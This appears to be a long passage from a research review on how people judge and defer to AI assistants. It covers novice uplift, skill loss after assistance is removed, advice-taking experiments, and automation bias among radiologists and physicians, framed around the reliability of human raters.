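Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested how far AI help could take people outside their own occupation. The researchers, from Harvard and Stanford, worked with 78 employees of IG Group, a British financial company. Twelve were web analysts who regularly wrote articles for its website, 26 were marketing specialists, and 40 were technologists such as software developers and data scientists. Everyone planned an article and then wrote it, and a random selection had AI help. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports the grades that IG executives gave, on a scale from 1 to 5:

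| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With AI, all three groups planned articles about equally well. The marketing specialists also wrote them nearly as well as the web analysts, but the technologists hit what the researchers call a wall. Their articles were no better than those of technologists without AI, who averaged 3.42. (Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, gives 3.42 as the grade with AI, which makes little difference to the result.) Rand reports that AI still cut the average time participants took to write an article from 87 minutes to 22.

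The experts were only twelve web analysts divided between two conditions, so a difference of 0.04 between them and the marketing specialists means very little. The technologists' shortfall of more than half a point is harder to dismiss, and the interviews help to explain it. *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), co-written by one of the researchers, describes technologists who cut the "marketing spin" from the AI's drafts, shortened them too much for search engines and deleted the lines that invited readers to act. A data scientist told the researchers that he had not fully understood what the AI was doing and had "added random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing. Others, according to Harvard Business Review, pasted in what the AI had written, and neither group could tell which parts of the draft were good.

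The gap between novices and experts can also close, and even reverse, while a gap opens between the novices and their assistant. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little biology experience difficult questions from eight benchmarks. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several of the leading models of 2025. AI access raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. (Zhang and colleagues describe this as making novices 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of a right answer, not of the accuracy rates.)

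Novices with AI outscored experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. They scored 41.3% against the experts' 31.0% on one of the three, and 27.7% against 22.2% on another. On the fourth, the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time. All the written tests also relied on the same ten novices, so these comparisons are better evidence about the effect of AI access than about how novices in general compare with experts.

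On most benchmarks, the best model working alone did better than the novices using it. It scored 49.2% to their 25.3% on one benchmark and 60.5% to their 42.2% on another. Partial copying would produce this pattern. Of the novices with AI, 83.1% tried to verify what it told them, so they were not completely passive. But Zhang and colleagues found that greater deference was associated with better scores.

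The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a public collection of very hard questions. Novices with AI scored 27.8% on it, compared with 21.1% for the best model and 10.7% for the average model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on less structured questions. But the researchers stopped collecting data on this exam early because a few participants had found its questions posted in full online, so the result is weak evidence that novices can improve on a model's answers.

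Novices with AI wrote answers about 38 words longer than those without it, and an extra 22% of their answers included step-by-step lists. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many answers contained text written by a model, not just reasoning informed by one. A developer who asks raters to explain their verdicts should expect the same problem, because a well-argued explanation may come from the assistant. Novices with AI were also more confident. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for novices without AI. This is still far from the justified confidence that sandwiching experiments were supposed to produce.

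### What remains when the assistant is gone

Taking the assistant away shows whether people have learned anything from it, but not whether they were deferring to it before. Ben, who used the assistant's quotations to check the claim about strawberries, would do worse without them, just as someone who had deferred would. But if people's performance stays high after the assistant is removed, they must have learned something.

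The support agents' assistant sometimes broke down for a few minutes or hours, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at chats during the larger outages. These chats were still about 15% to 25% shorter than before the agents had the assistant, which suggests that the agents had not only been passing on its suggestions. Agents who had used the assistant for a month were hardly faster during an outage, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster.

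Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement. Those who had often ignored them were no faster during outages, even after months of access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that agents learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer responded. If so, people can learn from following advice, provided they find out whether it worked, but a rater who clicks "Accurate" may never find out.

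The estimates from the outages are imprecise because outages were rare, and the chats that took place during them may have been unusual. The company also had no record of whether each chat solved the customer's problem, so the analysis covers only speed. An agent who had memorized phrases the assistant often suggested would be faster without being better at diagnosing a fault.

Right after participants sent their reply to the boss, Cruces and colleagues had them answer further questions about the same business problem without AI, including one about its root cause. People who had used AI did no worse than those who hadn't, and among the less educated, those who had used it did 0.171 standard deviations better. But a gap of 0.200 standard deviations between the education groups reappeared. Heavy AI users did well on the main task regardless of their own effort, but only those who had also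 worked hard did substantially better on the follow-up questions. Because participants had just seen the AI analyze the same problem, some may have remembered its diagnosis without getting better at diagnosing problems.

Experiments that test people on new problems have been less encouraging. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants a series of fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the result. After about ten minutes, the assistant disappeared without warning and everyone had three more problems to solve. The AI group solved 57% of them, while the control group solved 74%.

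That first comparison was biased against the AI group because Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass this filter by copying the AI's answers. When they repeated the experiment with an unaided pretest as the filter, the difference shrank, with the AI group scoring 71% and the control group 77%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76% and 89%. Part of the drop came from people giving up. In the reading experiment, the AI group skipped 8% of the final questions and the control group 1%, which could account for at most about half of the difference. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers, so people with more at stake might have kept trying.

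How people had used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who asks for hints, although the groups had done about equally well on the pretest. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

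Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, measured skill before and after a 20-minute period with optional AI help. Their 132 participants had to put six objects in the right order from a set of logical clues. Afterwards, people who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles placed 4.15 objects correctly on average and took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 4.99 objects and 78 seconds for people with similar earlier performance who had never asked for help. Lighter users did about as well as their matches. The researchers couldn't match people on everything that leads someone to ask for help.

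Participants were randomly assigned assistants that revealed different amounts. The more helpful assistant, which revealed the positions of three objects, improved performance while it was available but had no significant effect on average performance afterwards. Stronger and weaker participants differed, however. Among people who never had AI, the stronger half later placed 4.82 objects per minute and the weaker half 3.36. Among those who had used the more helpful assistant, the stronger half placed 5.19 and the weaker half 2.63. The groups were small, but the gap between strong and weak participants was wider after AI help than without it, the opposite of skill compression. The weaker participants had relied on the assistant more and turned to it sooner.

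Good performance with AI can therefore be a poor guide to what someone can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), another study of logic puzzles, found that people consistently scored higher with AI than they later did without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better in a game with AI help tended to do worse without it, with a correlation of −0.31. After the unaided round, those who had used AI still rated their own success more highly than people who had never had it, although they had not done reliably better. The only group that clearly benefited had explained their own thinking to the AI in at least 40% of their messages.

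### Producing work and judging it

Nearly all these people were producing something, whether a reply, an article or the solution to a puzzle, while a rater judges something that already exists. An assistant can improve a novice's work by doing it for them, which is fine for a customer who only needs their software to run. But a developer who pays a rater wants the rater's own judgment, and producing better work with an assistant doesn't show that this judgment has improved.

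Programming offers some of the best evidence on the difference, because programmers have to find errors as well as write code. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 people who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second, but the AI group was not significantly faster. All 52 then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the work, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.

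The two groups differed most on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin chose these questions because people need the same skill to notice when AI-written code is wrong. Participants without AI had run into more errors of their own and had to fix them, which probably gave them more practice. The groups differed least on questions about reading code, which both had done during the tasks.

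Screen recordings showed several ways of using the assistant. Four people had it write all their code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Another four repeatedly asked it to find faults or confirm that their code was correct, and scored only 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors, and scored 65%. Two let the AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it. They scored 86%, although their work would have looked much like that of the people who delegated everything. The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, but the results suggest that asking an AI to check something can teach a person very little about how to check it.

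The study also shows that unaided skill can be hard to measure. In two early pilots on a different crowdwork website, 25% to 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin had to switch websites and record participants' screens. Without such precautions, a developer who tries to measure raters' unaided accuracy may be counting answers that raters got from another AI.

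The IG Group experiment suggests that people's ability to judge depends on what they are judging. According to Harvard Business Review, when the technologists planned an article, they only had to decide whether a proposed topic was good enough, and they managed this with AI help. To judge the finished text, they had to know how marketing should sound. Raters may likewise be able to judge an answer's outline but miss faults in its details.

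Few studies have followed people who judge claims for a living, or followed anyone for long. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, describes a four-week experiment by Rani and colleagues in which people discussed claims with an AI. Their accuracy rose while they had help, but their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve from session to session, and their accuracy on new items immediately after using the AI declined over the weeks. The experiment had no comparison group without AI, so the decline may have had another cause, such as boredom. Trattner also cites a study in which doctors found bowel growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations before their hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, though other things at the hospitals may also have changed.

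Trattner proposes two measures to separate the effect of having help now from the effect of having had it before. The tool-removal cost is the difference between people's accuracy with the assistant and their accuracy without it at the same point in time. The epistemic transfer effect compares how accurate people are later, without help, depending on whether they practiced with the assistant or did something else. The later test must use new claims, since people may remember old answers, and must come after a delay.

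Suppose two groups of novices both start with an unaided accuracy of 60%. One group spends a month rating claims with an AI assistant, and the other spends it checking claims alone. Some weeks later, the first group scores 85% on new claims with the assistant and 65% without it, while the second group scores 70% without it. The first group's accuracy therefore drops 20 points when the assistant is removed, and its unaided accuracy is 5 points below the second group's. The novices who used AI have become better judges, but they would have learned more by checking claims themselves.

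## How much weight do people give to advice?

A rater who reads an assistant's verdict is taking advice, and psychologists have studied how people do that since at least the 1990s. Their standard method is the judge–advisor experiment, in which one person, the judge, answers a question alone, sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, had 30 undergraduates estimate the dates of 15 historical events, including the first opening of the Suez Canal. The students then went through the list again, this time seeing their first estimate next to an advisor's before giving a final estimate. In the sample display, the student's first estimate is 1905 and "advisor K" estimates 1830. The computer drew each piece of advice at random from 50 estimates that similar students had given earlier. The students never saw the correct dates, but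 they earned a small bonus for every final estimate that was more accurate than average.

The weight on advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A judge who moves from 1905 to 1880 has covered 25 of the 75 years, a weight of 0.33. Someone who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, and someone who adopts it completely has a weight of 1. (The canal opened in 1869, so the ideal weight here was 0.48.)

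An answer to a yes/no question can't move partway toward the advice, so experimenters count how often people switch answers, or ask about confidence as well. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems, participants rated their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice. These ratings can also identify people who waver without switching.

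### Discounting

Yaniv's judges gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. They had no good reason to favor their own estimates, since the advisers were fellow students and slightly more accurate. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) had already reported it, along with evidence that an adviser's good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. Judges in that study gave more weight to good advice than to poor advice but discounted both. Researchers still cite Bonaccio and Dalal's 2006 review, *Advice taking and decision-making*, for the general finding that people move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, by Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, covers 143 studies published between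 2006 and 2020.

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Soll and Mannes tested this in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*. Their participants tended to average two estimates when both came from other people, but often ignored the advice when one estimate was their own. Neither unequal access to reasons nor an inflated view of one's own ability fully explained the difference. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that discounting may be a sensible habit that people bring into the laboratory from everyday life, where trusting too easily can do serious harm.

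An average weight of 0.27 may describe few individual answers. In Yaniv's experiment, the weight was 0.3 or less in 58% of the individual answers and 0.7 or more in 22%. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, report that in four experiments by Soll and Larrick, judges chose either their own estimate or the adviser's outright in nearly half of all cases and averaged the two in about a fifth. A developer worried about deference needs to know whether 100 raters with an average weight of 0.27 all moved about a quarter of the way toward the advice, or whether 27 copied it and 73 ignored it.

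Even the full distribution shows only how much the advice influenced people, not whether they checked it. A judge may see "1869", remember that Verdi's opera *Aida* premiered in Cairo soon after the canal opened, work out that the date fits, and adopt it. That judge has a weight of 1 but hasn't deferred. Another judge who averages 1905 and 1830 has a weight of 0.5 without having checked anything.

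### Knowledge, distance and confidence

People who know more give less weight to advice. Yaniv divided the judges by the accuracy of their first estimates, and the more accurate half gave the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half. In a second experiment with 48 people, the more knowledgeable judges gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimate but only 0.17 to advice far from it. The less knowledgeable judges gave about the same weight to both, 0.44 and 0.49. A novice may therefore be less likely than an expert to treat a surprising answer as a sign that the answer is wrong.

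A third experiment, with 76 people, comes closer to measuring judgment. Yaniv generated the advice by moving each judge's first estimate a fixed number of years earlier or later, so that half the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. Judges gave more weight to the helpful half, roughly 0.34 against 0.28. Because the advice contained no knowledge about history, this difference must have come from something the judges already knew. It is the counterpart of r − w, the difference between the rates at which a rater accepts right and wrong verdicts. The judges could tell good advice from bad only slightly, and their average error hardly changed.

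Confidence in an answer can make people revise it more when advice contradicts it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. (A DGP is a data-generating process, here the way an AI system arrives at its recommendations.) Participants then received an AI assistant's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. People barely changed a confident answer when the AI agreed with it, but when the AI contradicted it, they changed it more than people who had been unsure.

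Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the opposite pattern. Suppose the AI says "Over 21" for 80% of the people who are over 21 and for 20% of those who aren't. After seeing that answer, someone who started at 50% should move to 80%, while someone who started at 5% should move only to about 17%. Kovach and colleagues found the same behavior among participants who knew how accurate the AI was and those who didn't. A rater's initial certainty may therefore offer less protection against a wrong assistant than one would expect. This is consistent with Yaniv's finding about distance, because a confident person who disagrees with the AI starts further from its answer and can move more in total while moving a smaller share of the way.

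Whether people ask for advice at all also depends on confidence. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, 2025), 200 people could consult an AI while writing plans for events. Those who asked for advice tended to have more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. Afterwards, those who had asked were more confident in the AI, and those who had declined were more confident in themselves, so both habits may be self-reinforcing.

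### How much weight does advice deserve?

Whether 0.27 is too low depends on how accurate the judge and the adviser are. Bednarik and Schultze work out the best weight for the case where their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Write J for the judge's average squared error and A for the adviser's. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the final estimate has an average squared error of

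(1 − w)²J + w²A,

which is smallest when

w = J / (J + A).

Equally accurate people should therefore give each other's advice a weight of 0.5. A judge whose average squared error is three times the adviser's should give the advice a weight of 0.75. The table shows the error of the final estimate under different policies, with the adviser's error set at 1.

| Judge's own error | With a weight of 0.27 | Averaging | Adopting the advice | With the best weight |
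|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 (weight 0.50) |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 (weight 0.75) |
| 9 | 4.87 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 (weight 0.90) |

When the judge and adviser are equally accurate, discounting advice does little harm. A weight of 0.27 already achieves nearly four fifths of the possible improvement. This fits Yaniv's results, in which advice cut the average error from 56 years to 45, and raising every weight by 0.17 to bring the average up to the best value would have reduced the error by only another 3% to 6%. Discounting does much more harm when the adviser is much better than the judge. In the bottom row, a judge who discounts as usual has nearly five times the error of one who copies the advice, and copying is almost as good as the best possible policy.

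To use the formula, the judge has to know roughly how the two compare. Bednarik and Schultze show that people who badly misjudge this can do worse than they would by averaging. The formula also relies on independent errors. If the judge and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes, the judge's own estimate is worth less. In the middle row of the table, the best weight reaches 1 when the correlation between their errors is about 0.58, at which point the judge has nothing to add. Shared mistakes also make agreement look more reassuring than it is. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, argue that people gain confidence from opinions that agree only because they aren't independent. A novice and an assistant who have relied on the same mistaken web page are in this position.

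The case for following a better adviser is even stronger with yes/no verdicts, because the rater can't compromise. In the earlier example, a novice is right 60% of the time and an assistant 85% of the time, with independent errors. Only the assistant is right in 34% of cases (0.85 × 0.40), and only the novice is right in 9% (0.15 × 0.60), so the assistant is right in 79% of their disagreements. It would still be right in 59% of its disagreements with an expert who is right 80% of the time.

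A novice who knows nothing else about an item should therefore always defer to the assistant, although the developer then gets only the assistant's opinion. The novice should overrule the assistant only with further evidence that is at least 3.8 times as likely to appear when the assistant is wrong as when it is right. A hunch is rarely that strong, but a quotation that directly contradicts the assistant's verdict easily can be.

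### Advice from algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave identical advice more weight if they believed an algorithm had produced it than if they believed other people had. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw the figure of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and guessed again. Those who thought the figure came from an algorithm gave the advice a weight of 0.45, and those who thought it was the average guess of earlier participants gave it 0.30. The label had a similar effect on forecasts of which songs would climb the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and on guesses about who would find whom attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Researchers had long assumed that people resist advice from machines, and the 119 researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the last of these results expected, on average,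 that people would prefer the human advice.

People still gave the algorithm too little weight. In another experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's estimate drew on the guesses of 314 people. They gave it a weight of 0.34, but the formula above gives the average of those guesses a weight of more than 0.99 if the guesses were independent and as good as the participant's own.

Experts gave algorithmic advice even less weight. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 professionals in US national security, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. Both groups estimated the weight of the person in the photograph and predicted three events: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack that year, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by mid-2017.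 The online participants gave more weight to algorithmic than to human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The online participants' forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' when the advice came from an algorithm, and about as accurate when it came from people.

Discounting the advice probably made the professionals less accurate, but the evidence is only three forecasts. In one of them, the advice gave a 12% chance of sanctions, and the sanctions happened, so anyone who ignored it was right to do so. The photograph experiment is limited because its advice was almost perfect. People who followed it more closely were bound to improve, and nobody had a chance to reject a bad figure.

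The best-known evidence of resistance to algorithmic advice comes from Dietvorst and colleagues, whose 2015 paper coined the term "algorithm aversion". As Logg and colleagues describe it, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than the human alternative. They were more forgiving of their own mistakes than of the algorithm's. But people who had not seen the algorithm perform either preferred it or had no preference. When Logg and colleagues repeated that part of the study, 88% of people chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. This suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is attachment to one's own opinions.

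The two findings are compatible because people start out fairly trusting and lose that trust when they see errors. Raters often have no answer key, so they may never see the errors that would make them more cautious.

### When the AI is always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied how language models, which can answer almost any question in fluent prose, affect people who are free to decline to answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. It answered that Monica drives a Fiat 500, but she drives a Toyota Aygo.

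In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. In a repeat that used stored wrong answers instead of the live model, the rates were 44% and 3%. The last experiment displayed the advice automatically, which made little difference. When no money was at stake, people declined 35% of the questions without AI and 1% with it.

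With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. If participants had used the AI only on questions they would otherwise have left blank, its errors would not have reduced the number of correct answers. The drop therefore means that many people gave up an answer they knew or would have guessed correctly. Yet people with AI were far more confident, averaging 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues describe similar experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident.

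Three of the experiments also tested whether money would help. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer, so answering was worthwhile only if they had a better than even chance of being right. The first of these experiments mentioned the payments only at the start, and they had no significant effect on how often people declined. The next included a reminder with every question, and the share of questions declined by people with AI rose from 2% to 8%. With the same incentives, people without AI declined 41%.

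Money helped more with accuracy. When the advice appeared automatically, money doubled the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, so people must have overruled the AI more often, not just consulted it less. People without AI still did about twice as well, getting 27% right. In the experiment that mentioned the payments only at the start, the average participant would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions with AI and about 8 cents without it.

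Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who trusted such an unreliable adviser can't have been delegating sensibly. Trusting it did turn out badly, but the decision may still have been sensible, because participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. When the researchers tried the same six questions on three leading models, all three failed on Monica's car but often answered the others correctly. Someone who has usually received good answers from chatbots has reason to give a new one considerable weight, and if they think it is right more than half the time, answering is the better bet.

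The experiments can't show whether people could distinguish good advice from bad, because almost all the advice was bad. They measure w, the rate at which people accept wrong advice, but have no r to compare it with. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test what happens when the AI is usually right. Their results are strong evidence that an AI answer can override what people know, and that people accept many wrong answers. Psychologists call this pattern automation bias.

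### Advisers with a track record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the advice. Participants answered 30 tricky questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each. For the first four conversations, the researchers told the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it could argue for either answer, whatever it had done before.

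When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which models to trust, following previously helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, they followed consistently unhelpful models 48% of the time and helpful ones 38%. Trust in the helpful models tended to be high from the start rather than building gradually, and it fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes, much as Yaniv and Kleinberger had found with human advisers.

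These participants also gave their own answer first, as in the older experiments, but they did not discount the AI heavily. In the fourth experiment, which included feedback, they followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Conversation seems to be part of the reason, since Jones and colleagues found that chatting with a model was much more persuasive than simply being told its answer. But people don't always act on their higher opinion of AI advisers. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found language models more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but neither kind of advice changed their decisions about donating money.

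Feedback can also teach people which adviser to trust without helping them notice when that adviser is wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 24 people had a model that argued for a false answer after being right four times. Their confidence shifted towards that answer by about 46 points on average, almost the same as the 45 points for everyone whose model had been helpful. Across the four experiments, only participants who had been very confident beforehand were persuaded more by advisers arguing for the truth than by advisers arguing for a false answer.

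## What do novices and experts do when the machine is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. It can cause errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, as Anna does when she marks the false blueberry sentence as accurate. It can also cause errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a rater might read CriticGPT's comment about "/safedir2", confirm it by testing such a path, and never look for a second bug that CriticGPT missed. That rater would have evaluated the comment but still deferred to CriticGPT about whether the code had other bugs.

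Researchers first studied this bias in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave people a simulated flight task. Some of them had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Participants could also see the instruments, which were always right. People with the computer did worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed events that the computer didn't announce, and they followed recommendations that contradicted both their training and the instruments.

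Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attributes both errors to how people divide their attention. People doing several tasks shift their attention away from the one the machine is handling, which works well until the machine fails. Heavy workloads therefore make the errors more likely. Parasuraman and Manzey found them in both novices and experts, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent them. If so, raters who must rate hundreds of sentences should defer more than raters who can take their time, and hiring experts won't be enough to prevent deference.

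### Mammograms and brain scans

Radiology is a good place to compare beginners and specialists because both can read the same medical images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) the clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

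| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The least and most experienced groups differed by only 2.6 points when the suggestion was right, but by 25.7 points when it was wrong. The overall gap therefore depends heavily on how often the assistant is wrong. With wrong suggestions on 30% of the images, these figures give an overall gap of about 9.5 points. With wrong suggestions on 5%, the gap would be less than 4 points, even if the radiologists' behavior didn't change.

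The inexperienced radiologists seem to have had almost no sense of which suggestions to trust. They chose the suggested category 79.7% of the time when it was right and at most 80.2% of the time when it was wrong. The second figure is a maximum because some of their wrong answers may not have matched the suggestion. The very experienced radiologists chose the suggested category 82.3% of the time when it was right and at most 54.5% of the time when it was wrong.

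These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how much each group would have got right without help. Only 12 images had wrong suggestions, and those errors didn't come from a real AI system. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used commercial software and its own mistakes. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in brain scans of 20 patients. They read each scan once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm.

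Without the software, the three least experienced readers, all trainees with a year or less in neuroradiology, gave a rating of "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 judgments of these harmless structures. When they could see the software's marks, they gave that rating in only 7 of 30. Three certified neuroradiologists gave it in 19 of 30 judgments both with and without the software.

The software also helped the trainees find all of the real aneurysms, up from 69% without it and slightly more than the neuroradiologists' 97%. But the trainees' specificity, which measures how well readers avoid false alarms, fell from 0.81 to 0.66, while the neuroradiologists' rose from 0.88 to 0.94, widening the gap from 7 to 28 points. With so few readers, neither group's change in specificity was statistically significant.

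Kim and colleagues built their study around false alarms, so it reveals little about errors of omission. The readers' comments suggest such errors would have been likely, since many assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch everything and worried little about aneurysms it might have missed. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up on a marked spot even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk. An expert can thus record a decision that agrees with the machine despite privately disagreeing with it. The same could happen to a rater who fears losing work for disagreeing with the assistant.

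### Physicians with flawed chatbot advice

Language models give their advice in fluent prose, which might make it harder to doubt than a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

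Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of flawed advice, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If that group did as well as the first on the sound half, and the cases were about equally hard, they named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors probably did more harm to those who consulted it than the averages show. Every participant received recommendations, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

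Radiologists in the United States resisted wrong advice much better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 of them 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. They averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Some worked alone, and others saw advice from GPT-4 with its errors left in. Those who saw a single suggested diagnosis gave the same answer as GPT-4 in 81% to 90% of the cases where it was right, depending on whether its explanation was also right. They did so in 25% to 31% of the cases where it was wrong.

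Another group saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When the top diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists gave it as their answer 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list makes it harder to think of diagnoses that aren't on it. A third group saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis and had the highest accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning, which they say helped the radiologists spot errors. But this group followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, so one unusually difficult case could change these rates considerably.

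Specialists may resist wrong advice partly because they take less notice of advice in general. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a language model's lists of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased answers removed much of the improvement, and showing the model's reasoning didn't restore it.

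### Cognitive surrender

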